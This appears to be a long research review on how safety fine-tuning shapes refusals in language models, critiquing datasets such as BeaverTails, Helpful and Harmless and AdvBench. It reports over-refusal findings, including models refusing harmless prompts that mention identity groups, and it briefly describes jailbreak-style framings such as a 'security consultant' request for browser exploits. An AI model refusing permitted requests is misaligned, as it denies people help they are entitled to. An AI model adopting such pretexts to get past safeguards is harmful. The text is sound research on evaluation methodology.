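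Some of that contrast may come from the null token rather than from harmfulness. To answer a safe request, the model needs information about every text token to transform it. To answer an unsafe one, it needs only the information that the request is unsafe, because the output is always the same repeated symbol. It can discard everything else, which would leave fewer directions for the activations to vary in. Jain and colleagues give this kind of explanation for another of their results. They found that small changes to an unsafe request affect the output less after safety training, and they point out that the answers to unsafe requests vary less. A harmless task whose correct answer is always some other single token, repeated, would help test this. If its activations also stretched out along one line, the 62% would have more to do with constant outputs than with refusal. Real refusals are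 repetitive, but they often name the subject or suggest an alternative, so producing them can require more information about the request.

### Words with an identical twin

The 2 task tokens left out of safety training allow a test that would be hard to run in English. Each stands for exactly the same cipher as one of the 10 tokens that were included. The model learnt both tokens in each pair during its early training and can carry out the cipher when given either one.

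A researcher can therefore write the same unsafe request twice, once with the familiar symbol and once with its twin. The rest of the text, the length and the correct transformation are identical. If the model refuses one request and carries out the other, the reason can only be the symbol and its history in training.

English has no such twins. "Build" and "construct" are close, but people use them in different settings. For example, "construct a sentence" sounds more natural than "build a sentence". Translating a request changes its meaning less, but it changes the grammar, the length and how much similar text the model was trained on. Outsiders also rarely know what a chatbot's safety training contained, so when a chatbot refuses a request in Welsh, the reason may be only that it was trained on Welsh refusals.

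Jain and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 strings in which one of the two task tokens was a held-out one. The models carried out the instructions with an accuracy of between 92% and 100%, depending on the training method and learning rate. They had learnt to refuse almost perfectly with the familiar symbols, so the refusals depended on the symbols much more than on what the symbols do. (The team also reports that prompts designed to get round a refusal tend to produce activations like those of safe prompts, so the learnt correction barely affects them.)

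How far this carries over to English is less clear. The thousand strings all rely on the same 2 symbols, and another pair might have given a different figure. More importantly, little in its training would lead a model to group 12 arbitrary symbols by meaning. A large language model is trained on millions of sentences containing "build" and "construct" and represents the two words similarly, so its refusals may extend from one to the other far more easily. The experiment shows that refusal can fail to generalise even when the meaning is exactly the same, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a chatbot.

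### The check on Llama

Jain and colleagues tested whether their findings hold for real models by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Safe and unsafe requests again formed separate clusters in the chat models but not in the pretrained ones. In Llama 2, the weight change again pointed mostly in directions that the old weights couldn't produce, and activations moved further from their old range for unsafe requests than for safe ones.

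But the prompts were also synthetic. According to the paper's appendix, the team wrote about 50 by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, with a subset of 100 for evaluation. Each combines a task with an object, as in the artificial language. The printed safe examples include designing a cycle, writing a story and teaching French, and the unsafe ones include designing a bomb, hijacking airplanes and poisoning the environment.

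The check changed the model but kept the same kind of prompt. It was worth doing because a failure would have made the findings look like a quirk of tiny networks. But it can't show whether the findings hold for what people type. To test that, a researcher has to keep the model the same and change the prompts. The small model knows no English and Llama has never learnt the artificial language, so the researcher has to use Llama alone to compare simple task-and-object prompts with logged user prompts, which are often long, vague about their purpose, or part of a conversation.

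The English prompts also lost some of the control that justified the artificial language. Four of the five published unsafe examples have a task that sounds harmful whatever follows it (hijack, steal, injure and poison). The fifth uses "design", which also appears in the safe examples, along with write, help, teach and compose. If the rest of the set is similar, a model could separate most of the prompts by the verb alone, which the pairs of Zheng and colleagues prevent.

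The Llama comparison also mixes the effects of safety training with those of instruction training. The pretrained model has had neither and the chat version has had both, whereas the models in the artificial setting differ only in safety training. The clusters might therefore appear because the chat model has learnt to refuse, or because it has learnt to read a prompt as a request at all. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They controlled for it in the small model with a copy that had extra instruction training and no refusals, but they explain that Meta never released a version of Llama with instruction training only.

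Jain and colleagues write in their paper's conclusion that several claims "directly transfer to more realistic setups". They describe the evidence better in their conference slides, where they more cautiously present the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses" and say they verified "(some)" of their claims on Llama.

### Which substitution claim survives

The check on Llama supports only the least demanding of the three substitution claims, that the same mechanism is at work, and only for short synthetic prompts in English. It couldn't test whether training methods rank the same way, because each model had only one chat version. Neither the 62% nor the 92% is an estimate for any deployed system.

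Later work has filled one of the gaps. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave further safety training to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already follows instructions. The resulting changes therefore didn't come from learning to follow instructions, although Meta had already given the model some safety training. The harmful prompts were requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, disguised in various ways. Half of the data consisted of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal. These prompts are much more varied than "design a bomb", but they still aren't user logs.

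The team measured how the activations moved during training and counted the directions needed to account for most of the movement. With supervised training, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the number peaked around the twentieth layer. A single dominant direction was a good predictor of whether the model would refuse. So far these results agree with those from the artificial language, although the measures are different and the 62% has no direct counterpart.

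But Pan and colleagues also found smaller directions that mattered, some of which responded to hypothetical stories or role-play. The artificial language couldn't have revealed these, because nothing in it corresponds to a story. Training probably produced them because the disguised prompts contained many such framings. If so, the kind of prompt affects how many parts the mechanism appears to have, even when the main part is the same. Logged prompts might add other directions, such as one for a user's stated profession or one for something said three messages earlier.

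Other results are harder to reconcile with the paper. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found no part of the weight change from safety training that was specific to safety. They identified the main directions of that change, then trained the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers, keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. Compared with random directions, these made both the maths training and the harmful training more effective. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

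The teams disagree partly because they measured the safety change from different starting points. Ponkshe and colleagues started from a base model, as Jain and colleagues had to do with Llama, so the change they measured includes whatever the model learnt about answering requests in general. In the artificial language, the starting model already followed instructions. The teams also asked different questions, so both answers could be right. One team asked which prompts set off the weight change, and the other asked whether later training uses the same directions.

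Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions. This can be consistent with the clusters, because activations at 1 and 3 on the same line share a direction completely and still form two groups. But the result does undermine the stronger reading of Jain and colleagues' work, that safety training adds a separate component which a developer could find and protect. That idea is still in use. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to keep the internal structure of refusal stable while a model trains on something else, and reports that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does the most damage in the middle and late layers. The clusters in the artificial language were also clearest in the later blocks.

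Of the findings from the artificial language, the ranking of training methods has held up least well. In that language, DPO separated safe and unsafe requests more than supervised training did. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how far training moved a model's hidden states on prompts from two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval for harmless requests and SaladBench for harmful ones. DPO moved them less than supervised refusal training did, and made the model only modestly safer. How far hidden states move is a different measure from how far apart the clusters of safe and unsafe requests are, and either ranking could depend on settings such as the learning rate. Still, these results don't support choosing DPO on the basis of the artificial language.

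The remaining claim, about mechanism, is that safety training changes a model's activations mainly along a few directions, and that one of them largely determines whether the model refuses. Results on grammar strings, short English requests and disguised benchmark prompts support this. None of these results comes from running both synthetic prompts and logged user prompts through the same model, so the claim remains a well-supported hypothesis for real prompts.

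## What real harmful-prompt datasets bring into an experiment

To repeat an experiment on real prompts, a researcher needs a set of them labeled harmful or harmless. Whether crowdworkers or users wrote the prompts, the researcher inherits other people's decisions about what to collect and what counts as harmful. These decisions can change the measured effect of safety fine-tuning, and can even make real and synthetic prompts seem to give different results when the model responds to both in the same way.

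### Wrong labels

BeaverTails, a dataset that papers from 2026 still use, shows how often people disagree about what is harmful. In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a small early instruction-following model, answer questions from Anthropic's red-teaming collection and one other source. More than 70 crowdworkers then judged whether each question-answer pair was safe. In the full release, an average of 3.34 workers judged each pair, and they agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time.

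Suppose every pair has a correct label and each worker independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. So the agreement rate in BeaverTails is about what a 10% error rate would produce. A majority vote of three such workers would be wrong only about 3% of the time, but workers who follow the same guidelines may make the same mistakes. The smaller release of BeaverTails has only one worker per pair, so no vote is possible.

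To see what a 10% error rate does to a result, take 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and a model that refuses 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The true gap is 60 points. If annotators mislabel 10 prompts of each kind, the group with harmful labels contains 90 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, and the other group contains the reverse. The measured refusal rates are

harmful label: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
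harmless label: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

and the gap appears as 48 points. The measured effect of fine-tuning shrinks by the same fifth. If training widened the true gap from 20 points to 60, the noisy labels would show it widening from 16 to 48. A researcher who compared cleanly labelled synthetic prompts with these would find a weaker effect on the real ones, and could wrongly conclude that the synthetic result doesn't carry over.

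Labeling errors shrink the measured gap in refusal rates more when harmful prompts are rare, as they are in chatbot logs. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the error rates are the same, annotators label 90 harmful prompts and 90 harmless ones as harmful. The model refuses half of the prompts labeled harmful and about 21% of the rest, so the measured gap is 29 points instead of 60.

Random errors like these only shrink the gap. Errors that depend on topic can create a gap where none exists if the model's refusals also depend on topic. Suppose 100 of the 200 prompts in the balanced set are about drugs and 100 about fraud, and half of each are harmful. The annotators are nervous about drugs, so they mark 10 harmless drug questions as harmful, and they miss 10 harmful fraud questions. The error rate is still 10% for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that refuses every drug question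 and answers every fraud question can't tell harmful from harmless, so its true gap is zero. But 60 of the 100 prompts labelled harmful are about drugs, compared with 40 of the 100 labelled harmless, so the model appears to have a gap of 20 points. If the same annotators also labelled the training data, fine-tuning could teach the model their bias, and the test results would wrongly show an improvement.

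Real labelling errors depend on the kind of prompt. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, without seeing the original labels. The students disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. They changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of plain ones. The team chose 1,275 prompts that were hard for its classifiers, so these aren't error rates for the whole dataset. WildGuardMix is also partly synthetic, as *PAM* (2025) notes. The students' labels seem somewhat better than the originals, since a classifier trained with them scored 0.811 on held-out data, compared with 0.800 with the original labels.

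Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for label errors automatically. They converted each text into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together, and flagged labels that differed from those of nearby texts. They flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets, with 6.96% in BeaverTails and 12.36% in Anthropic's red-teaming collection. For comparison, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average label error rate of 3.3% for ten commonly used datasets.

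The flags are a rough guide. The team had people check them only for Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The checkers found 415 of 1,000 flagged labels wrong, so most flags were false alarms. But they also rejected 189 of 1,000 labels that the method had passed. Since the method flagged under 5% of the toxicity labels, the checkers would presumably reject about 20% of the whole collection. For BeaverTails, the team estimates statistically that 15.4% of safe pairs and 11.1% of unsafe ones have the wrong label, nearly twice as many errors as the method flagged. In a balanced set, those rates would reduce a 60-point gap to about 44.

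The method also assumes that similar texts deserve the same label. Matched pairs are similar texts with different labels by design, so the method could flag their correct labels as errors. A safer check is to have people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and to compare error rates across topics and kinds of prompt.

### Disputed labels

Some prompts have no label that everyone would accept. The students in the study by Ferrao and colleagues rated "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" as completely harmful, but another team might call it childish. The students' agreement on whether prompts were harmful or safe was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

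The right label can also depend on whose rules apply. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never diagnose, while a stricter developer might refuse all critical medical questions. The paper also tested existing safety classifiers on 180 BeaverTails examples. Llama Guard 4 matched the dataset's labels on 50% of them and WildGuard on 80%. These figures alone don't show whether Llama Guard was wrong or was applying a different standard. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined a classifier's apparent mistakes by hand and found that a substantial share involved ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels.

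A disputed label distorts a study of fine-tuning when the developer and the annotators have different rules. If a model learns to refuse all medical questions and the test set labels half of them harmless, the result looks like over-refusal, though the training did what the developer wanted. Repeated voting can find such prompts, and *DT-Guard* (2026) relabels a case as borderline when the vote splits two to one. It is better to report refusal rates for borderline prompts separately than to drop them and keep only the easy cases, as happened when Zheng and colleagues cleaned their pairs.

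### Labels on the answer

BeaverTails labels each question and answer together as safe or unsafe. In one pair, the question is how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the answer is that you can't legally do so. The dataset labels the pair unsafe, and the method of Zhu and colleagues changes the label to safe. Neither label indicates whether the question itself was harmful. Alpaca-7B might have refused the question on one attempt and suggested a method on the next. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) keeps only BeaverTails prompts that have at least one safe and one unsafe answer. Sorting prompts by these labels would put every one of those prompts in both groups.

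Many of the "safe" pairs could contain a harmful request that got a safe answer, so using their prompts as harmless ones would be a serious mistake. A model that correctly refused these requests would seem to over-refuse. Taking harmful prompts from the "unsafe" pairs, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) does with a random sample of 625, is less risky because most of the questions come from attempts to provoke a model. But this favours questions that Alpaca-7B handled badly and can include harmless questions that got offensive answers.

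A similar problem arises with Anthropic's red-teaming collection, which scores whole conversations for harm. Zhu and colleagues also split these into single exchanges and gave each its conversation's label. As a result, an exchange in which the user says "I just need help coming up with a plan" and the assistant offers to help was labeled harmful. Some of the 12.36% of labels they flagged in that collection may therefore come from the splitting rather than from the original raters.

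Grouping the rows by prompt shows how many prompts carry both labels, a problem that people can fix by relabeling the prompts without seeing the answers. It also shows how many different prompts the dataset contains. The full BeaverTails release has 333,963 rows but only 16,851 different prompts, about 20 rows for each. A random split of the rows would put many of the same prompts in both training and test data, and the fine-tuned model could do well by remembering them.

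### The audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset

In Helpful and Harmless, the Anthropic preference dataset whose answers Bianchi and colleagues decided not to use, the "harmless" answer is the less harmful of two, however bad it is. For the harmlessness half of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model, without a definition of harm to guide them, and then picked the more harmful of two answers.

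In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited these choices. They read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then classified a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations by hand.

| Category | Share | What the chosen answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to perform, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense |
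| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or insults a minority, but the alternative was worse |

The researchers annotated the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so there is no agreement rate. Telling an evasive refusal from a failure to understand also takes judgement. But even if half of the unhelpful answers were really refusals, only about a third of the "harmless" choices would be acceptable.

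The prompts also vary in how harmful they are. Many concern theft, drugs or violence, but one worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. A researcher who treats every prompt as harmful will count a helpful answer to that question as a failure of safety training.

The team also trained three older models on the data, choosing ones without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from this dataset. After training on the helpful half alone, GPT-2 large refused about 0.1% of both the harmless and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. After training on both halves, it refused 61.2% of the unsafe prompts and 33.7% of the harmless ones. It also picked up some of the failures, with the word "sorry" appearing in 20% of its outputs, and the trained models became more likely to apologise for not understanding the question. The team detected refusals by searching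 for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it may have counted some confused answers as refusals. Reading a sample of the outputs would show how many.

### Topic, length, language and format

The two halves of Helpful and Harmless differ in more than harm. The helpful conversations are longer on average, and many are about cooking, history or holidays, while the harmless half is full of slurs and crime. When Chehbouni and colleagues ran an automatic topic analysis on both halves, the only topic they shared was the general back-and-forth between the worker and the assistant. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, and "old" and "young" in the helpful half. A model trained on this data could learn to refuse when a prompt mentions certain groups.

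To test this, the team took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and substituted 50 identity terms into each. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The team then removed every training conversation whose prompt contained one of the terms and retrained the model. Refusals of harmless prompts fell for almost all the terms.

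However, the filtering didn't make GPT-2 better at telling the harmless ordinary XSTest prompts from the unsafe ones. Its refusal rate fell to 23.2% for harmless prompts and 49.2% for unsafe ones, so the gap hardly changed (27.5 points before, 26.0 after). Filtering also left less training data. Removing the same number of conversations at random would have shown how much of the fall in refusals came from the smaller dataset.

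Researchers can introduce similar confounds by taking harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. BeaverTails prompts average about 14 words, whereas WildChat prompts are written in many languages and can be up to 700,000 characters long. If the harmful prompts come from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from WildChat, a model that learns to refuse short English questions will appear to recognise harm.

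To detect this, a researcher can try to predict the labels from the suspected confound alone, for example with a simple classifier given only the word count, the language and whether the prompt is a question. If the classifier does much better than chance, the model could be using the same shortcut. The researcher can then compare refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts of similar length and form. If the gap disappears, fine-tuning probably trained the model to refuse based on length or form, not harm. A classifier given only a list of each prompt's words can test for topic in the same way, though some words, such as "bomb", really are evidence of harm.

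### Datasets built from one another

Many BeaverTails questions are the opening questions of conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming collection, so getting the same result on both datasets may not be an independent replication. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes another preference dataset that reuses BeaverTails prompts. Bianchi and colleagues also took their training prompts from the red-teaming collection, so a model trained on their data may have already seen some of the requests in a BeaverTails test.

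The overlap makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose two test sets of equal size share a fraction s of their prompts, and a researcher averages one model's refusal rates on them. The uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts is that of a single set multiplied by

√((1 + s) / 2).

The second set reduces the uncertainty by 29% if it shares no prompts with the first, but by only 5% if 80% of the prompts are the same. Any bias in the shared prompts, such as Anthropic's workers favouring certain crimes, also appears in both results, so their agreement looks like confirmation.

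Datasets with different names can contain the same prompts. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses BeaverTails for fine-tuning and safety evaluation, and reserves PKU-SafeRLHF for a separate set of models to avoid contamination. The two datasets come from related projects at the same university, so this precaution can be relied on only if someone has also compared their prompts.

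An exact text search will miss some matches, because Ji and colleagues added context to questions that seemed too short and Bianchi's team turned questions into instructions. The search should also cover near-duplicates, for example by comparing vectors as Zhu and colleagues did. It is safest to keep all versions of a question together, in either the training data or the test data.

### Prompts the model has already seen

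Public prompts may also have appeared in a model's earlier training data, a concern Chu and colleagues raised about real harmful text. If a model already refuses 98% of a well-known test set, further fine-tuning can raise the rate by at most two percentage points, so a good method will look useless. Comparing real and synthetic prompts is also unfair if the real ones have been public for years and the synthetic ones are new.

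Earlier training on public safety datasets could also make a model look less safe, because these datasets contain harmful answers as well as refusals. More than half of the question-answer pairs in BeaverTails are labelled unsafe, and a model trained on them may have learnt to give harmful answers to those same questions.

Researchers can check for such exposure by comparing a model's refusals of published prompts with its refusals of new paraphrases of similar length. A large difference in either direction suggests that the model is reacting to the familiar wording. A small difference is weaker evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because the model may also have learnt about the request in other words. Where possible, researchers can use a model whose training ended before the prompts became public, though such models are old and may behave differently from current ones.

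### Whose prompts end up in a log

Logged user prompts come from whoever happened to use the service. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations. People reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so the team expects its users to be unusually interested in technology. They may know more about security than most people, or ask in more technical language. If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model responds to technical wording, an experiment on WildChat will overstate how much fine-tuning changes the model's responses to everyone else.

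Researchers then narrow the sample further. Kim and colleagues removed conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic, along with prompts that were not in English, were longer than 7,000 characters, or began with known jailbreak text. These filters suited a study of ordinary security questions, but a study of refusal that reused the filtered data would miss many of the most openly harmful requests.

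From the remaining 1.7 million prompts, language models picked out 14,727 about security and privacy. The team read 50 from each of nine categories, regardless of category size, and judged 31 of the 450 (6.9%) to be harmful or offensive requests, such as how to gather information about a contact without their knowledge. Because the categories were sampled equally, 6.9% isn't the share among all security and privacy prompts, or in WildChat as a whole. If harmful requests are concentrated in a rare category, 6.9% is too high.

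Taking a prompt out of its conversation can also change its meaning. The team checked 171 security and privacy prompts and found that 10 (5.8%) depended on earlier messages. This matters little for a study of topics, but it could matter more for a study of refusal if users reveal a harmful purpose in one message and make the request in the next.

A researcher can check how much the sample matters by comparing its topics and languages with those of a log from another service, and by reporting the effect of fine-tuning separately for each large group. A skewed mix matters little if the effect is similar across groups, but if the effect varies, the average applies only to this mix of users. Neither check accounts for people who are missing from the log.

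### Which correlations to remove

A good objection to removing every confound is that some are part of the problem a deployed model has to solve. People who want something harmful often put the request in a story or give a professional excuse. One WildChat user asked the model to act as a security consultant and list 100 exploits for the Chrome browser "so we can review and fix them". Another wanted to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, for educational purposes. Kim and colleagues point out that requests from attackers and defenders can look alike. If a researcher removes these excuses, the remaining prompts test whether a model recognises a bare request for exploits or a botnet, which is reasonable to test but doesn't show whether the model copes with what people send.

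Researchers should correct wrong labels, such as a question about soup marked as harmful, whatever they are studying, because these labels are simply errors. The context around a harmful request is a real feature of how people make such requests. Studies of how users fare should therefore keep it, while studies of what a model has learnt to recognise can control it, for example by putting the same professional excuse around harmless requests.

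To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether a correlation would survive if another team had collected the prompts differently. The difference in length between BeaverTails and WildChat probably wouldn't, because it comes from combining two sources. But length can also be real structure. Kim and colleagues inspected long WildChat prompts and found many attempts to get round the model's safety training, along with pasted code and documents. Extreme length in a log may therefore be evidence of what a user wants, but it is weak evidence because many long prompts are ordinary work.

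Even a real correlation may be one that a model shouldn't use. Suppose prompts mentioning Muslims were harmful more often than average in a chatbot's traffic because some users ask for insults. A model that refused every prompt that mentions Muslims would block those requests, but it would also refuse Muslims asking about their own lives. A developer could leave the correlation in the test data to measure how often the model refuses such harmless questions, and still balance the training data so the model doesn't learn the correlation.

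## What synthetic prompts bring into an experiment

Researchers who generate their own prompts can control the length, grammatical form and topic, and they don't have to rely on other people's labels. But they can only match prompts on features they have thought of, and the generator adds features they haven't. Some controls, such as dropping unclear questions, also create confounds.

### The generator's style

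Language models have recognisable writing habits. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in passages that seven models wrote about financial risk. It identified the right model 98.7% of the time. If one model writes the harmful prompts and another model or people write the harmless ones, fine-tuning could therefore teach a model to refuse prompts written in the first model's style. The effect is probably weaker for short prompts, since a 14-token question contains fewer clues to its source than a whole passage.

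Paraphrasing doesn't reliably fix this. When another model paraphrased the passages, Armstrong's classifier still identified the original author 53.1% of the time. When the rewriting also imitated company reports, accuracy fell to 29.0%, about twice the rate expected from guessing. But this classifier was trained only on the original passages. A classifier also trained on examples of the rewriting scored over 99%. A model being fine-tuned is in the same position as the second classifier, because it trains on the rewritten prompts. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models' texts remain about as easy to tell apart after paraphrasing or translation.

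Templates can also reveal the label. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models that grade answers, reports this mistake in its own benchmark. A script rotated through the templates in step with the alternation of correct and incorrect answers, so the template alone showed which answers were correct. The paper recommends working out what a system with no ability would score before reporting any model's score.

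To check for a style confound, a researcher can train a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts written by one generator, then test it on prompts written by another. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the classifier learnt the first generator's style. To fix this, the researcher can have each generator write equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so that style no longer predicts the label. Zheng and colleagues did this with a single generator, which wrote both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair.

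### A narrow range of prompts

Balancing the generators doesn't make their prompts varied. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that 16 models relied heavily on a small set of words, opening phrases and rhymes across about 1.1 million poems. Which ones they repeated depended on the model's family and size and on the prompt. A model that writes 500 harmful requests may likewise use only a few ways of asking.

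Using several generators helps somewhat. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on general questions with answers written by people, by one model or by several models. The human answers had more varied wording than the generated ones, scoring 89 against 80 out of 100. Models trained on answers from several generators predicted human text better than those trained on answers from one. The study varied the answers, not the prompts. Mixing generators had no simple effect on how readily the fine-tuned models complied with harmful questions, which also depended on the size of the generators.

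Using several models to generate prompts doesn't remove a habit that they all share. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the evidence, partly because the original work compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to look different. Even so, when Schaeffer's team asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. A researcher who asks 15 models for a question about burglary may mostly get the same question. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so it makes sense to vary the instructions as well as the model.

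*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diversity matters for safety data. To generate bad answers, such as toxic or sycophantic ones, for training a detector, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activations, which pushes its answers towards the chosen fault. Stronger pushes made the whole set more repetitive in seven of eight combinations of model and fault, but individual answers lost much less of their variety, so someone reading them one at a time could easily miss the repetition.

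The team then replaced the original bad answers in the detector's training data with the generated ones. Only 41 of 136 configurations produced a better detector than simply prompting a model for bad answers did. Answers that showed the fault most clearly tended to produce worse detectors. A score that combined clarity, coherence and diversity predicted the detector's quality more consistently than one without diversity. However, the main correlations were moderate and came from 28 runs per fault. The study is about answers and detectors, so it's only indirect evidence that varied prompts would improve research on refusal.

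One of the team's measures can also be used to check quickly how repetitive synthetic prompts are. A researcher can cut the synthetic set and a set of logged prompts to similar lengths, then compress each set as a whole with an ordinary file compressor to see which shrinks more and is therefore more repetitive.

### Near-duplicates and effective sample size

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in the 520 prompts of AdvBench and in 200 prompts from HarmBench, both public sets of harmful requests. They converted each prompt into a vector and scored every pair for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. About 16% of its prompts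 had a near-duplicate at 0.85, and none did at 0.9.

Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and so benefits if free public datasets look inadequate. However, the prompts are public and the paper names the model that produced the vectors, so others can repeat the count. The comparison with mathematics problems is less convincing. Short commands for "step-by-step instructions" can look alike even when they concern different crimes, while mathematics problems vary in their names, objects and numbers. A fairer comparison would use short harmful commands that people agree are different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar comparison for open-ended answers and found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed a threshold of 0.8. Their vectors came from another model, so the numbers don't transfer directly,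 but the result is a reason to trust the 0.95 figure more than the 0.85 one.

Near-duplicates make a refusal rate look more precise than it is. If a model refuses one request for a guide to identity theft, it will probably refuse a reworded copy, so the copy adds little information. For n prompts in groups of average size m, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the model's responses are within a group. It is 0 if the responses are unrelated and 1 if the model always treats a group's prompts the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this standard correction to prompts made from templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per group, a ρ of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one.

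Using a similarity threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter sorted AdvBench's 520 prompts into 207 groups, with an average of 2.5 prompts each. If a model refuses 80% of the prompts, the 95% margin of error on that rate depends on ρ, the correlation between refusals within a group.

| ρ | Effective number of prompts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 296 | ±4.6 points |
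| 1 | 207 | ±5.4 points |

If the model treats near-duplicates identically, the true margin is almost 60% wider than one calculated from 520 prompts.

Uneven groups reduce the effective number of prompts further. If ρ is 1, ten prompts split into two groups of five count as two independent prompts, but ten split into groups of nine and one count as only about 1.2, because a single request nearly decides the result. Repetition also biases the refusal rate towards the requests with the most copies.

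The simplest fix is to keep one prompt from each group, as Golchin and Wetter did for their own tests, and to report the number of groups. Researchers who want to keep every prompt can use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for related questions. These count a group as one observation if the model always treats its members alike. But they can be unreliable for small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

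Removing prompts that appear in more than one benchmark can still leave many near-duplicates within a single benchmark. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five sources, including all of AdvBench, and removed the 27 that appeared in more than one source. Grouping near-duplicates in AdvBench alone, at a similarity threshold of 0.9, would have removed 313.

Real prompts also repeat. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.92 million conversations, many from chatbot logs, and had 690,000 left after removing similar requests, incomplete conversations and those not in English. A comparison of real and synthetic prompts should therefore count the groups of similar prompts in both.

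### Refusing by keyword

Much of AdvBench's repetition consists of alarming phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". Golchin and Wetter argue that real wrongdoers rarely write this way. This is plausible, but they compared the prompts with mathematics problems rather than user logs. They also found that refusals fell sharply when they removed the overt wording but kept the intent. A high refusal rate on AdvBench may therefore largely measure how a model reacts to such phrases.

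In *ToxiLab* (2024), open models of the Llama 2 generation wrote toxic text that was often repetitive, blunt and too obvious. Fine-tuning them on real examples made the text subtler but produced more duplicates. Newer models may well do better, but researchers still use AdvBench, which dates from 2023.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well words alone can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers combined harmful sets such as AdvBench with ordinary instructions or questions, and trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was over 95% for most combinations. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so some of the words may have indicated the dataset rather than the harm.

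Many claims that models recognise harm are based on classifiers trained on the models' hidden states. The team also trained classifiers of this kind, which were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labelled most of these prompts harmful, and their accuracy was only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had apparently learnt how harmful prompts in these datasets are phrased.

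This weakens the argument based on separate clusters in hidden states, including those in Jain and colleagues' Llama check. The models may still represent harm internally, because a classifier will use whichever difference is easiest to find.

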